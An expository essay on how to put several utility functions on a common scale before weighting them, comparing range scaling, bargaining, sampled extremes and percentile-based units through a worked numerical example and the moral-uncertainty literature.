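# Scaling utilities by sampled actions, percentiles or exact extremes

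## Why utilities need a common scale

Utility normalization puts several utility functions on a common scale so that they can be added. A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might choose, with larger numbers for the options the agent prefers. People need to add these functions when one decision has to serve several of them. An economist may want to sum the welfare of different people, a person torn between two moral theories may want to give each some influence, and engineers may train a program on more than one reward signal. The natural procedure is to take a weighted sum of the functions, but this is incomplete because the numbers in a utility function have no unit.

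### What preferences settle and what they leave open

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some function u. Roughly, the agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not run in circles. For any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good. A component shared by two gambles must not affect how the agent ranks them. The function u is "unique up to positive affine transformation", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Such a transformation multiplies the function by a positive number and adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

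Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves that two functions U and V that represent the same preferences can differ only in scale and zero point. The proof starts with two options x and y, with x preferred to y. Any option z between them has a U-value some fraction λ of the way from U(y) to U(x), so the agent is indifferent between z and a gamble that yields x with probability λ and y otherwise. Since V represents the same preferences, V(z) must lie the same fraction of the way from V(y) to V(x). V therefore equals αU + β throughout the interval, where α is V(x) − V(y) divided by U(x) − U(y). The same method extends the result to options better than x or worse than y.

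Suppose someone prefers a week at the seaside to a week in the mountains, and prefers either to staying home. They are also indifferent between the mountains and a gamble with a 30% chance of the seaside and a 70% chance of staying home. Utilities of 0 for home, 30 for the mountains and 100 for the seaside represent these preferences, and so do utilities of 5, 5.6 and 7.

So the order of the options is meaningful, and so are ratios of differences. In both functions, the step from home to the mountains is 30% of the step from home to the seaside. But *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* reports that decision theorists generally regard comparisons of levels, units and ratios across people as meaningless. On this view, averaging two people's functions is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*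 gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose utility functions alone could not make it true that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka.

### How the unit decides the sum

In a weighted sum of two objectives, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, replacing u₂ with ku₂ + c represents the same preferences for any k > 0. The constant c shifts every action's total by the same amount, so it cannot change which action scores highest, but k can, because it turns the weight w₂ into kw₂. Choosing a unit for u₂ is therefore mathematically equivalent to choosing its weight. Weights of 60% and 40% don't specify the relative importance of two objectives until their units are fixed.

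*Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives an example of what happens when utilities are not put on a common scale. An agent has 99% credence in average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, and 1% credence in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. In an otherwise empty universe, the agent can create either one person with utility 2 or a thousand people with utility 1 each. The first option scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2. The second scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. Total utilitarianism determines the choice because its numbers are larger, even though the agent considers the theory almost certainly false.

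Dividing total utilitarianism's numbers by 1,000 leaves all its preferences unchanged, but the first option now scores about 1.98 and the second 1.00, so the choice flips. Any multiplier below about 0.099 would also flip the choice.

The problem gets worse if we add a third theory, exponential utilitarianism. It was invented for this purpose and multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. If we give it a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and add the option of creating ten thousand people with utility 0.000001 each, its score for that option is around 10³⁰⁰⁴. Even multiplied by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that score outweighs everything else in the calculation. Philosophers call it fanaticism when an improbable theory dominates a decision because its stakes are enormous.

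The original numbers were arguably not arbitrary. In a universe with one person, average and total utility are equal, so the two theories already share a unit there. Jacob Ross has proposed fixing units this way, by finding a pair of possibilities on which two theories do not disagree and treating the difference in value between them as equal under both. This is reasonable, but total utilitarianism wins under that shared unit, which is the result that made the example troubling.

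A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested another way to set the scale, which is to give one dollar the same utility under every theory. The commenter also noted a problem with this. If a theory assigns very little utility to a dollar, its utilities would have to be multiplied by an enormous factor, which would also inflate the utility of everything else the theory counts as valuable.

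Some philosophers doubt that a correct scale exists. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe the question as still deeply controversial and give the hard case of comparing absolutist deontology with scalar utilitarianism. Absolutist deontology sorts acts into the permitted and the forbidden, while scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse, so it is hard to see what unit they could share. On the other side, William MacAskill has compared choiceworthiness (the strength of the reasons for an option) to electric charge. The choice between coulombs and faradays is arbitrary, but one object really has more charge than another.

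Statistical normalization instead rescales the utility functions so that a chosen statistical property, such as range or variance, is equal for all of them. If the functions represent moral theories, treating that property as equal is a substantive claim that needs an argument. It can be just a convention when a designer has chosen which objectives to combine, and the designer then has to consider whether the convention works well.

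### Scaling each objective alone, or all of them together

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* divides normalization procedures into individual and collective ones. An individual normalization rescales each utility function using only that function and the actions it ranks. The rescaled functions then go into the weighted sum. A collective normalization may also use the other functions and the weights, so the scale of one function can depend on the others.

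Bargaining solutions belong to the collective family. The best known is John Nash's, which treats the objectives as negotiators. It measures each objective's gain over a disagreement point, the result if they fail to agree, and selects the option with the largest product of gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, raise each gain to the power of the agent's credence in the theory, so that likelier theories count for more. Multiplying one utility function by k multiplies every option's product by the same power of k, so the same option wins whatever the function's scale. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) notes that the Nash solution can still be written with normalized utilities, but that the normalization doesn't change the outcome.

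Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant give the example of Jane, who is giving away her savings and is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours more births, and anti-natalism, which favours fewer. She can fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or malaria nets, in shares f, c and m. Her donation is worth 10f − 10c + 3m under the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m under the second. If the theories fail to agree, half the money goes to each theory's preferred initiative, the effects cancel, and the donation is worth 0 under both. The Nash product is largest when all the money goes to malaria nets, which gives 3 × 3 = 9.

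Multiplying the second theory's numbers by ten raises the product for the nets to 90, which is still the largest available. With the original numbers, an equally weighted sum comes to 3m and also favours the nets. But after the multiplication it becomes −45f + 45c + 16.5m, and all of Jane's money goes to contraception.

To get this immunity, somebody has to choose the disagreement point, and when the negotiators are moral theories there is no fact about what would happen if talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory and a lottery in which each theory dictates the choice with probability equal to the agent's credence in it. The worst-case candidate makes the bargain sensitive to extreme options again, since making one theory's worst option worse changes all of that theory's gains.

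Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the Nash solution can depend on how decisions are divided up. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in two theories and faces two unrelated choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund extinction-risk reduction or help for local homeless people. The theories disagree about both, but each assigns much higher stakes to a different one. If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to flip a coin for each. If she treats them as a single choice among four combinations, it can pick the combination that follows each theory on its higher-stakes choice. A weighted sum with fixed scales gives the same answer either way, provided the theories agree that the two issues are separable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. That is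 a good reason to take individual normalization seriously, even though it must deal directly with the problem of units.

### The vocabulary of scaling

The action space is the set of actions or policies over which an objective is evaluated and scaled. It can be larger than the set of options the agent currently has. *Statistical normalization methods* calls a method narrow if it sets a new scale for each decision from the options in that decision, and broad if it sets one scale for all the decisions the agent might face.

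A reference distribution is a probability distribution over the action space. If the space is finite and there is no reason to favour one action over another, the obvious choice is a uniform one. An objective's value for an action drawn from this distribution is a random quantity with a maximum, a minimum, an average and a spread, and a scaling method uses one or more of these. Range scaling divides the objective by the difference between its exact best and worst values, while variance scaling divides it by its standard deviation. If an objective has the same value for every action, both divisors are zero, but the objective can be left unscaled because it cannot affect the choice.

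Another commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* pointed out that in practice the action space is often too large to list, and proposed that a good method should be easy to carry out by sampling.

The 95th percentile of an objective is the value that 95% of the reference distribution lies at or below. The gap between two percentiles, say the 5th and the 95th, can serve as a unit. An action's percentile rank is the share of the reference distribution that it equals or beats, so an action that equals or beats 700 of 1,000 equally likely actions has a percentile rank of 0.7. Replacing utilities with ranks changes more than the unit. It keeps the order of the actions but discards the size of the gaps between them, so it is not in general a positive affine transformation, and it can change which of two gambles has the higher expected value under an objective.

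A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Personal wealth is the usual example, and adult height is the usual contrast. One very tall person barely changes a crowd's average height, but one billionaire can account for most of its average wealth.

### A running example

The methods give different results in a small example with 1,000 equally likely actions and two objectives. Objective A has weight 0.6, and its values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Objective B has weight 0.4, and its values are spread the same way on 999 of the actions. On the remaining action, O, B's value is 10,000, which accounts for about a sixth of B's average. B has no heavy tail in the strict sense because the list of actions is finite, so O stands in for the extreme values that such a tail occasionally produces.

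Three of the actions matter for the choice:

| Action | Objective A | Objective B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 |
| Q | 70 | 60 |
| O | 0 | 10,000 |

The scale always comes from all 1,000 actions. The choice has two versions, one between P and Q only and one that also includes O, the extreme action. Even when O is not an option, it is still in the action space and can affect the scale.

If a method divides each objective by a unit, its choice in both versions depends only on r, the unit for B divided by the unit for A. Moving from Q to P gains 10 points of A and loses 20 points of B. After weighting, P beats Q when 6 is greater than 8/r, so r must be above 4/3. Action O beats P when 3,984/r is greater than 48, so r must be below 83, and at any such r O also beats Q.

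| Ratio r | Choice between P and Q | Choice among all three |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4/3 | Q | O |
| Between 4/3 and 83 | P | O |
| Above 83 | P | P |

This second table omits percentile rank because that method replaces the utilities with ranks, which leaves no ratio of units to list. Instead, one has to add the weighted ranks of P, Q and O directly.

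## Scaling by the exact best and worst actions

Range scaling puts an objective on a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts the objective's lowest value and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest:

scaled u(a) = (u(a) − min u) / (max u − min u)

The formula uses the minimum and maximum over the whole action space. Only the division affects how a weighted sum ranks actions. The formula gives the same result for every positive affine transformation of an objective, so both sets of numbers for the holiday preferences become 0 for home, 0.3 for the mountains and 1 for the seaside.

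In the running example, objective A runs from 0 to 100 and objective B from 0 to 10,000, so r is 100. Action P scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.004, or about 0.482. Q scores about 0.422 and O scores 0.400, so P wins. A higher value under B would not have raised O's score, because O already gets the full 0.4 that B's weight allows. P gets 0.48 from objective A alone.

### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call the method the zero-one rule when they apply it to people. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that it is the only way to compare utilities across people if a utility function represents only the strength of someone's preferences. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject this claim in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* and describe several alternatives.

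Adding up range-scaled utilities gives relative utilitarianism. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for turning individual preferences into a social ranking. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom makes the social ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly dropped the part of this axiom that stops the social ranking from responding to the intensity of people's preferences. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms.

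In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) reach the same rule from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society all obey the axioms of expected utility, and that society follows any preference that everyone shares. Society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, but the theorem does not determine how large the weights should be.

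To fix the weights, Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference in probabilities. For any lottery, a person is indifferent between it and some gamble on their own best and worst outcomes. The probability of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's range-scaled utility. If one lottery has a range-scaled utility of 0.7 and another has 0.5, the person would give up 20 percentage points of probability of their best outcome to have the first instead of the second.

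Suppose two people have opposite preferences between two lotteries, both of strength s, and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom implies that society is indifferent too. So w₁s − w₂s = 0, and the two people's weights must be equal. The same argument works for every pair of people, provided their preferences differ enough for such lotteries to exist.

This argument depends mostly on how strength is defined, because someone who measured strength in standard deviations could accept the same axiom and arrive at a different rule. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure rests on a normative judgment. It treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not.

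Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods also normalize utilities, though they usually make each person's utilities add up to 1 instead of fixing the best and worst values. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects their reasons for normalizing, most of which apply to range scaling too. If people report their own utilities without normalization, a person who reports the highest number for every item gets every item.

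### Lockhart's principle

The philosopher Ted Lockhart applied range scaling to moral uncertainty in a 2000 book. Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, each theory's best available action counts as equally right, and each theory's worst counts as equally wrong. The exception is a theory that ranks all the available actions as equal. The principle is narrow, meaning that it uses a new scale for each decision.

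In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give an example with two equally likely theories and three options. The first theory values the options at 10, 9 and 0, and the second at 0, 90 and 100. Without scaling, the averages are 5, 49.5 and 50, so the third option narrowly wins. Lockhart's principle in effect divides the second theory's numbers by ten. The second option then wins with an average of 9, against 5 for each of the others. This seems sensible, since the second option is nearly the best under both theories.

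Lockhart defended the principle by comparing it to an election, which counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, called the principle arbitrary, because someone who wants to treat theories equally could just as well equalize the gap between the best action and the average one. Sepielli had already objected, in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006), that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake.

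*Moral Uncertainty* answers that this second complaint assumes the theories share a unit. If there is no fact about how their units compare, there is no fact about which theory has more at stake. People would still need a way to decide, and they would have reason to want one that does not favour any theory in advance. But this only supports using some neutral rule, and Lockhart did not show that range scaling is the most neutral one.

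### What speaks for the range

Range scaling is attractive mainly because it caps every objective's range at 1 before weighting. An objective with weight w can therefore change the difference between two actions' scores by at most w. For example, exponential utilitarianism, with its credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, can contribute at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to any action's score.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong compared five possible units: the range, the gap between the maximum and the mean, the gap between the mean and the minimum, the variance, and the mean difference (the average gap between two randomly drawn actions). He called range scaling the dumbest of the methods he examined but found it had the best formal properties.

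| Property | Range | Max − mean | Mean − min | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit for an objective and its negation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same unit after someone adds duplicate actions | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Same unit after someone merges worlds that no objective distinguishes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No | No | No | No | No |
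| No incentive to misreport an objective | No | No | No | No | No |

An objective and its negation rank the actions in opposite orders with the same gaps, so it is hard to see why one of them should get more influence. Objective B, for example, has a mean of about 60, a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 10,000. If we use the gap between the maximum and the mean, the unit for B is about 9,940, but the unit for its negation is about 60. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use this kind of asymmetry to reject both Sepielli's alternative and a similar one from the economist Amartya Sen, which amounts to equalizing the gap between the mean and the minimum. This weakens the charge of arbitrariness, because the most obvious substitutes are worse.

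Duplicating an action does not change the range, because a copy cannot be better than the best action or worse than the worst. The other four methods depend on how common each value is, so copies can change their units.

The third property concerns an agent that will learn which of several worlds it is in before it acts. Suppose that two of the worlds differ only in the colour of the ink on some document, which none of the objectives depend on. The best policy takes the best action in each world, so its expected value is the sum of each world's probability times its best value. Merging the two worlds leaves that sum unchanged, and the same goes for the worst policy. Merging does change the variance of a random policy's value, because the policy chooses separately in each world while they are unmerged, and its good and bad choices partly cancel out. Armstrong considered this a big worry for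 variance scaling, because an agent could no longer ignore irrelevant details when working out its scale.

Suppose someone with utility function u is about to lose control of every decision to an opponent who wants to minimize u. Armstrong also interpreted the range as the most utility this person would give up to stay in control. This is 100 points for objective A and 10,000 for objective B, and range scaling counts the two amounts as equal.

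The method seems odd under this reading, since few people face an opponent like that. Armstrong saw no clear reason why the worst possible policy should matter, and he suspected that a scale based on it would invite extortion. He preferred the gap between the maximum and the mean, which is how much an agent gains by keeping control from someone who chooses at random. He thought of an agent's job as moving the outcome from random to best.

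A geometric argument also supports using the range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord start from the idea that equally likely theories should have equal influence. A flat objective, which gives every action the same value, has no influence, so one could measure an objective's influence by its distance from the nearest flat one. If distance means the largest gap at any single action, the nearest flat objective is halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and the distance is half the range, which is 50 for A and 5,000 for B. The conclusion depends on this choice of distance, since the ordinary straight-line distance supports variance scaling instead.

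### Bipolar theories, outlier theories and Sophie

The range depends only on the highest and lowest utilities and ignores how the rest are distributed. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show what can go wrong by contrasting two kinds of moral theory. Under a Bipolar theory, nearly all options are close to one of two levels of value. An example is the view that violating rights is forbidden and everything else is allowed, with little difference among the forbidden acts or among the allowed ones. Under an Outlier theory, most options are roughly equal in value, but a few are extremely good or bad.

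Range scaling gives both kinds of theory a range of 1. An everyday choice can span almost all of that range under a Bipolar theory but only a small part of it under an Outlier theory. Objective B in the running example has the same problem as an Outlier theory, because 999 of its 1,000 actions lie in the bottom hundredth of its scale.

Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism. The best possible outcome under the utilitarian theory is worth ten billion happy lives, and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Utilitarianism requires her to lie, but absolutism forbids it. Range scaling makes the lie as wrong under absolutism as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism.

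Suppose that Sophie's family has five members, and that each happy life counts as +1 and each life of agony as −1. Saving the family is then worth 5 out of a range of 20 billion, or 0.00000000025. Weighted by 99%, this is about 40 million times smaller than the 0.01 that absolutism contributes, so Sophie must not lie. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that this holds even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%, which they find incredible.

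The cap does not prevent this result. It limits how much absolutism can add to the total, but it also shrinks the utilitarian stakes in ordinary decisions, in this case by far more. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly complained that the method gives overwhelming weight to theories under which nothing very bad can happen.

I think the case is a strong objection to range scaling over all conceivable options, but not to Lockhart's version. If the only options at the door are to lie or not to lie, the option each theory ranks higher gets 1 and the other gets 0, so lying scores 0.99 overall and not lying scores 0.01.

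### Dependence on irrelevant alternatives

In the running example, P wins and O comes last of the three. Deleting O from the action space cuts objective B's range from 10,000 to 100 but barely changes objective A's. P then scores 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 and Q scores 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66, so removing the last-placed action changes the winner from P to Q.

The reversal happens because Q's 20-point lead over P under objective B grows from 0.2% of B's range to 20% when O is removed, while P's lead under objective A stays at 10% of A's range. Deleting almost any other action would have made no difference, because the scale depends only on the best and worst actions under each objective.

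An unattractive alternative can have the same effect. If B's value for O were −10,000 instead, O would be the worst action under both objectives, but B's range would be 10,100 and P would still beat Q. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the rule of adding up zero-one utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this sensitivity.

Some dependence on other options is hard to avoid. Dhillon and Mertens open with a quotation arguing that if we can observe only preferences, we can tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing both with further options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds that no normalization satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one objective determine the outcome or overrides unanimous preferences. Range scaling stands out because so much can depend on a single action.

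Lockhart's narrow version is especially vulnerable, because the scale changes with every new set of options. With only two options, it amounts to a majority vote weighted by credence, and majority votes can produce cycles. Suppose three equally likely theories rank three options as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, from best to worst. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all by two theories to one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that every narrow statistical method produces cycles, and they prefer broad scaling partly for this reason.

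*Moral Uncertainty* tentatively takes the opposite view, although MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works. Its main practical argument is that people can roughly survey the options in front of them, but have little idea where an option stands among all conceivable ones. The book also expresses doubt that cyclical choices would let someone exploit the agent by offering it a series of trades that leave it worse off.

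Using one broad, fixed action space for every decision avoids the cycles. Dhillon and Mertens assume a set of alternatives large enough to include each person's best and worst options, so no added option could stretch the scale. But such a set also contains the remote extremes that caused the problem in Sophie's case. Range scaling therefore produces either a scale that shifts from one decision to the next or a stable scale that depends on outcomes the agent may never encounter.

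Gonczarowski and Segev propose measuring the range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options, including gambles, that cannot be improved on for one person without making someone else worse off. Its best and worst values for each objective correspond to what engineers call the ideal and nadir points. Options off the frontier no longer affect the scale, which rules out useless alternatives such as the version of O with a value of −10,000. The remedy is only partial because rare, extremely good options still affect the scale. The original O, for example, stays in because no other action comes close to it under objective B.

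### Missing and hard-to-find extremes

If the action space has no best or worst option under a theory, the formula has no range to divide by. Under total utilitarianism, for example, adding happy people always makes a world better, and adding people whose lives are not worth living always makes it worse. *Moral Uncertainty* credits Sepielli with this objection and notes that variance scaling can still handle many unbounded theories, as long as extreme values are rare enough. Narrow range scaling also avoids the problem when the agent has finitely many options.

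Even when the extremes exist, they can be hard to find. Checking every action is easy for a list of 1,000, but an agent that may face 100 different situations, with two possible actions in each, has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰. Finding an objective's maximum over those policies means optimizing for that objective alone, and finding its minimum means optimizing for its negation. Ten objectives therefore require solving twenty optimization problems before starting on the combined one.

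Some problems have a structure that makes the exact best and worst outcomes easier to find. When each person receives one item, a person's best and worst outcomes are their favourite and least favourite items. The frontier version is harder because it requires finding the worst item that a person could receive in an efficient allocation. Gonczarowski and Segev found an algorithm that does this in a reasonable time, even though the closely related problem of deciding whether a given person can receive a given item in an efficient allocation is computationally intractable.

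Most problems have no such shortcut. The commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* who proposed sampling also warned that an adversary may be able to exploit a method that enumerates policies, by influencing which ones it enumerates. In practice, people usually settle for the largest and smallest values they have found so far.

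## Estimating the extremes from a finite sample

Sampled-range scaling divides an objective by the gap between its largest and smallest values in a finite sample of actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the game-playing program MuZero, gives a well-known example. MuZero's search rule combines value estimates with probabilities, so it needs values between 0 and 1. Scaling by the highest possible score would have required knowledge of each game, so MuZero instead uses the smallest and largest values in the part of the game tree it has searched so far.

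*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a recommender system that applies the method to a small sample of candidate lists for each request. The system predicts each list's clicks, orders, sales and long-term value. It then rescales each type of prediction so that the highest value in the sample becomes about 1 and the lowest becomes a tiny positive number. A list can therefore score about 1 for clicks even if its predicted clicks barely exceed the lowest in the sample.

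### How high the best draw ranks

Suppose we draw n actions independently from the reference distribution, and the objective's values have a continuous distribution. Each draw's percentile rank is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The n ranks divide that interval into n + 1 gaps, which by symmetry have the same average length. The highest rank lies one gap below 1, so it averages n/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. For 100 draws, this is about 0.990.

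Each draw misses the top fraction q of actions with probability 1 − q, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one action from the top 0.1%, we need 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 2,995 draws. The top 1% takes only 299, and in general the number needed is about 3/q. Estimating the range requires actions from both ends, and a 95% chance of reaching both the top 0.1% and the bottom 0.1% takes about 3,700 draws.

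These figures assume that every draw is a usable action. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) gives a version for problems in which only a share ρ of the draws satisfies the constraints. The number of draws needed rises to about 3/(ρq), so if one draw in ten is usable, reaching the top 0.1% takes about 30,000 draws.

The number of actions doesn't appear in these formulas. Even for an agent with 2¹⁰⁰ policies, 2,995 draws will probably include one from the top 0.1%. But that top 0.1% contains about 10²⁷ policies, and the best of them may be far better than the rest. Suppose the agent faces 100 situations, and in each one the right action scores 1 point and the wrong action scores 0. A random policy scores about 50, and the best of 2,995 random policies typically scores 67 or 68. Possible scores run from 0 to 100, but the sampled scores span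 only about 35 points.

*SNEAK* (2021) acknowledges this limitation. It uses the same formula to explain why a search tool for software engineering needs so few samples, but its analysis considers only the rank of the option found, not how far that option is from the best one in value.

### How the maximum grows with the sample

The gap in value depends on the tail of the distribution. *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) defines the typical maximum of n draws as the value that one draw in n exceeds on average. For a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, this is 1 − 1/n, so the sample maximum converges to the true maximum. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, it is ln n, and for a normal distribution, it is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

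A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. The probability that a draw exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. The typical maximum of n draws is m × n^(1/α), so with α = 2 it grows tenfold when n grows a hundredfold.

| Distribution | Typical maximum, 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
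| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Pareto with minimum 1 and α = 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The normal figures are lower than √(2 ln n) because that approximation is poor at practical sample sizes. For 100 draws it gives 3.03 standard deviations. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, quotes a correction term that lowers the estimate of the average maximum to about 2.56.

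These examples generalize because the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions. One is for bounded values, another for tails that shrink faster than any power of x, and the last for power-law tails such as the Pareto. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies the same classification to best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

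The tail also determines how much the maximum varies from sample to sample. Pruszczyk and Schehr show that for a normal distribution the maximum becomes more predictable as the sample grows, and for an exponential one its spread stays the same. For a power law, the spread grows in proportion to the maximum. If two people each draw a large sample of the same size from a Pareto distribution with α = 2, one person's maximum has a 40% chance of being at least twice the other's. Drawing more actions does not reduce this chance.

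The sampled range therefore depends partly on how many actions are sampled. Suppose one objective has a normal distribution and another has a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 2. If the sample grows from 100 actions to 10,000, the normal objective's average range rises from about 5.0 to 7.7 standard deviations. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for the median of the largest draw, which for the Pareto objective rises from 12 to 120, so its range grows about elevenfold. Scaling by the range so reduces the Pareto objective's influence, relative to the normal objective, to about a seventh of what it was, although neither objective has changed.

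Two identical objectives can also end up with different weights if one is easier to evaluate and so gets a larger sample. With an exponential distribution, 10,000 draws give a range nearly twice as large as 100 draws do, so the objective with the larger sample would count for about half as much.

Extrapolating beyond the sample might correct for this, but only crudely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) fitted a trend to the ten largest values in a sample to predict the maximum of a much larger sample, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. That accuracy can be useful for anticipating rare events, but when setting a unit, a much smaller error could change the decision.

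The estimated extremes also depend on which solutions are sampled. Evolutionary optimizers improve a population of candidate solutions over many rounds, often scaling each objective by its smallest and largest values in the current population. These candidates are not independent draws. *Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) notes that the nadir point, which holds each objective's worst value on the Pareto frontier, is generally harder to estimate than the ideal point.

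In *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, Mogami and Tanabe (2026) studied optimizers that search only the part of the frontier near a target chosen by the user. These optimizers do not try to find the ends of the frontier, so they estimate the range badly. Even when the objectives already had equal scales, the optimizers had great difficulty covering a target region defined in normalized units, but covered one defined in the original units much more easily. Normalization only introduced error in those problems because there was no difference in scale to correct.

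### Estimating a percentile instead

A fixed percentile behaves differently, because a larger sample brings the estimate closer to a fixed number. The relevant bound comes from a 1956 theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz. We can estimate the rank of any value by the share of the sample at or below it. The theorem limits the largest error in these estimated ranks:

P(largest error > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

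With 1,000 independent draws, the right-hand side is 5% when ε is about 0.043, so we can be 95% confident that every estimated rank is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one. Getting every rank within one point with the same confidence takes about 18,400 draws. These figures don't depend on the number of actions or how heavy the tails are.

The original theorem left the constant in front of the exponential unspecified. Pascal Massart proved in 1990 that it can be 2, and Bartl and Mendelson note in *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (2023) that this value cannot be improved. The bound covers one objective at a time. If we use the same 1,000 actions for ten objectives and allow each a tenth of the 5% failure probability, the margin rises only to about 5.5 points.

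The bound is also loose near the ends of the distribution, where estimated ranks vary less. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves a local version that accounts for this. With 1,000 draws, it limits the error in all ranks above the 95th percentile to about 2 points.

An estimate can be accurate in rank but far off in utility. Under objective B in the running example, utility is 100 at rank 0.999 and 10,000 at rank 1. A rank error of 0.001, far smaller than the bound allows, can therefore produce a utility error of 9,900.

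More generally, the estimated value of a percentile has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n) / f, where p is the percentile as a fraction and f is the density of the distribution at that point. This follows from a formula in *Exact extreme, order and sum statistics* (2023). The square root is the typical error in rank, and dividing by the density converts it into utility. The error is large where actions are sparse, because f is small there.

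For 1,000 draws from a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 2, the 95th percentile is about 4.5, with a standard error of 0.3. The 99.9th percentile is about 32, with a standard error of roughly 16. Percentile-spread scaling, which divides an objective by the gap between two percentiles, is thus much easier with the 5th and 95th percentiles than with more extreme ones.

### Breakdown points

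An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace with arbitrary values to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the finite-sample version in 1983. For a single percentile p, *When large n is not enough* (2015) gives the breakdown point as the smaller of p and 1 − p. The breakdown point is therefore 5% for both the 5th and the 95th percentile, and so for the spread between them.

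Replacing a single value can make the range and the standard deviation arbitrarily large, so their breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the sample grows. The table compares the three units for 1,000 values spaced evenly from 0 to 100, before and after one value is replaced with 10,000.

| Unit | Breakdown point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1% | 29 | 316 |
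| Gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles | 5% | 90 | About 90 |

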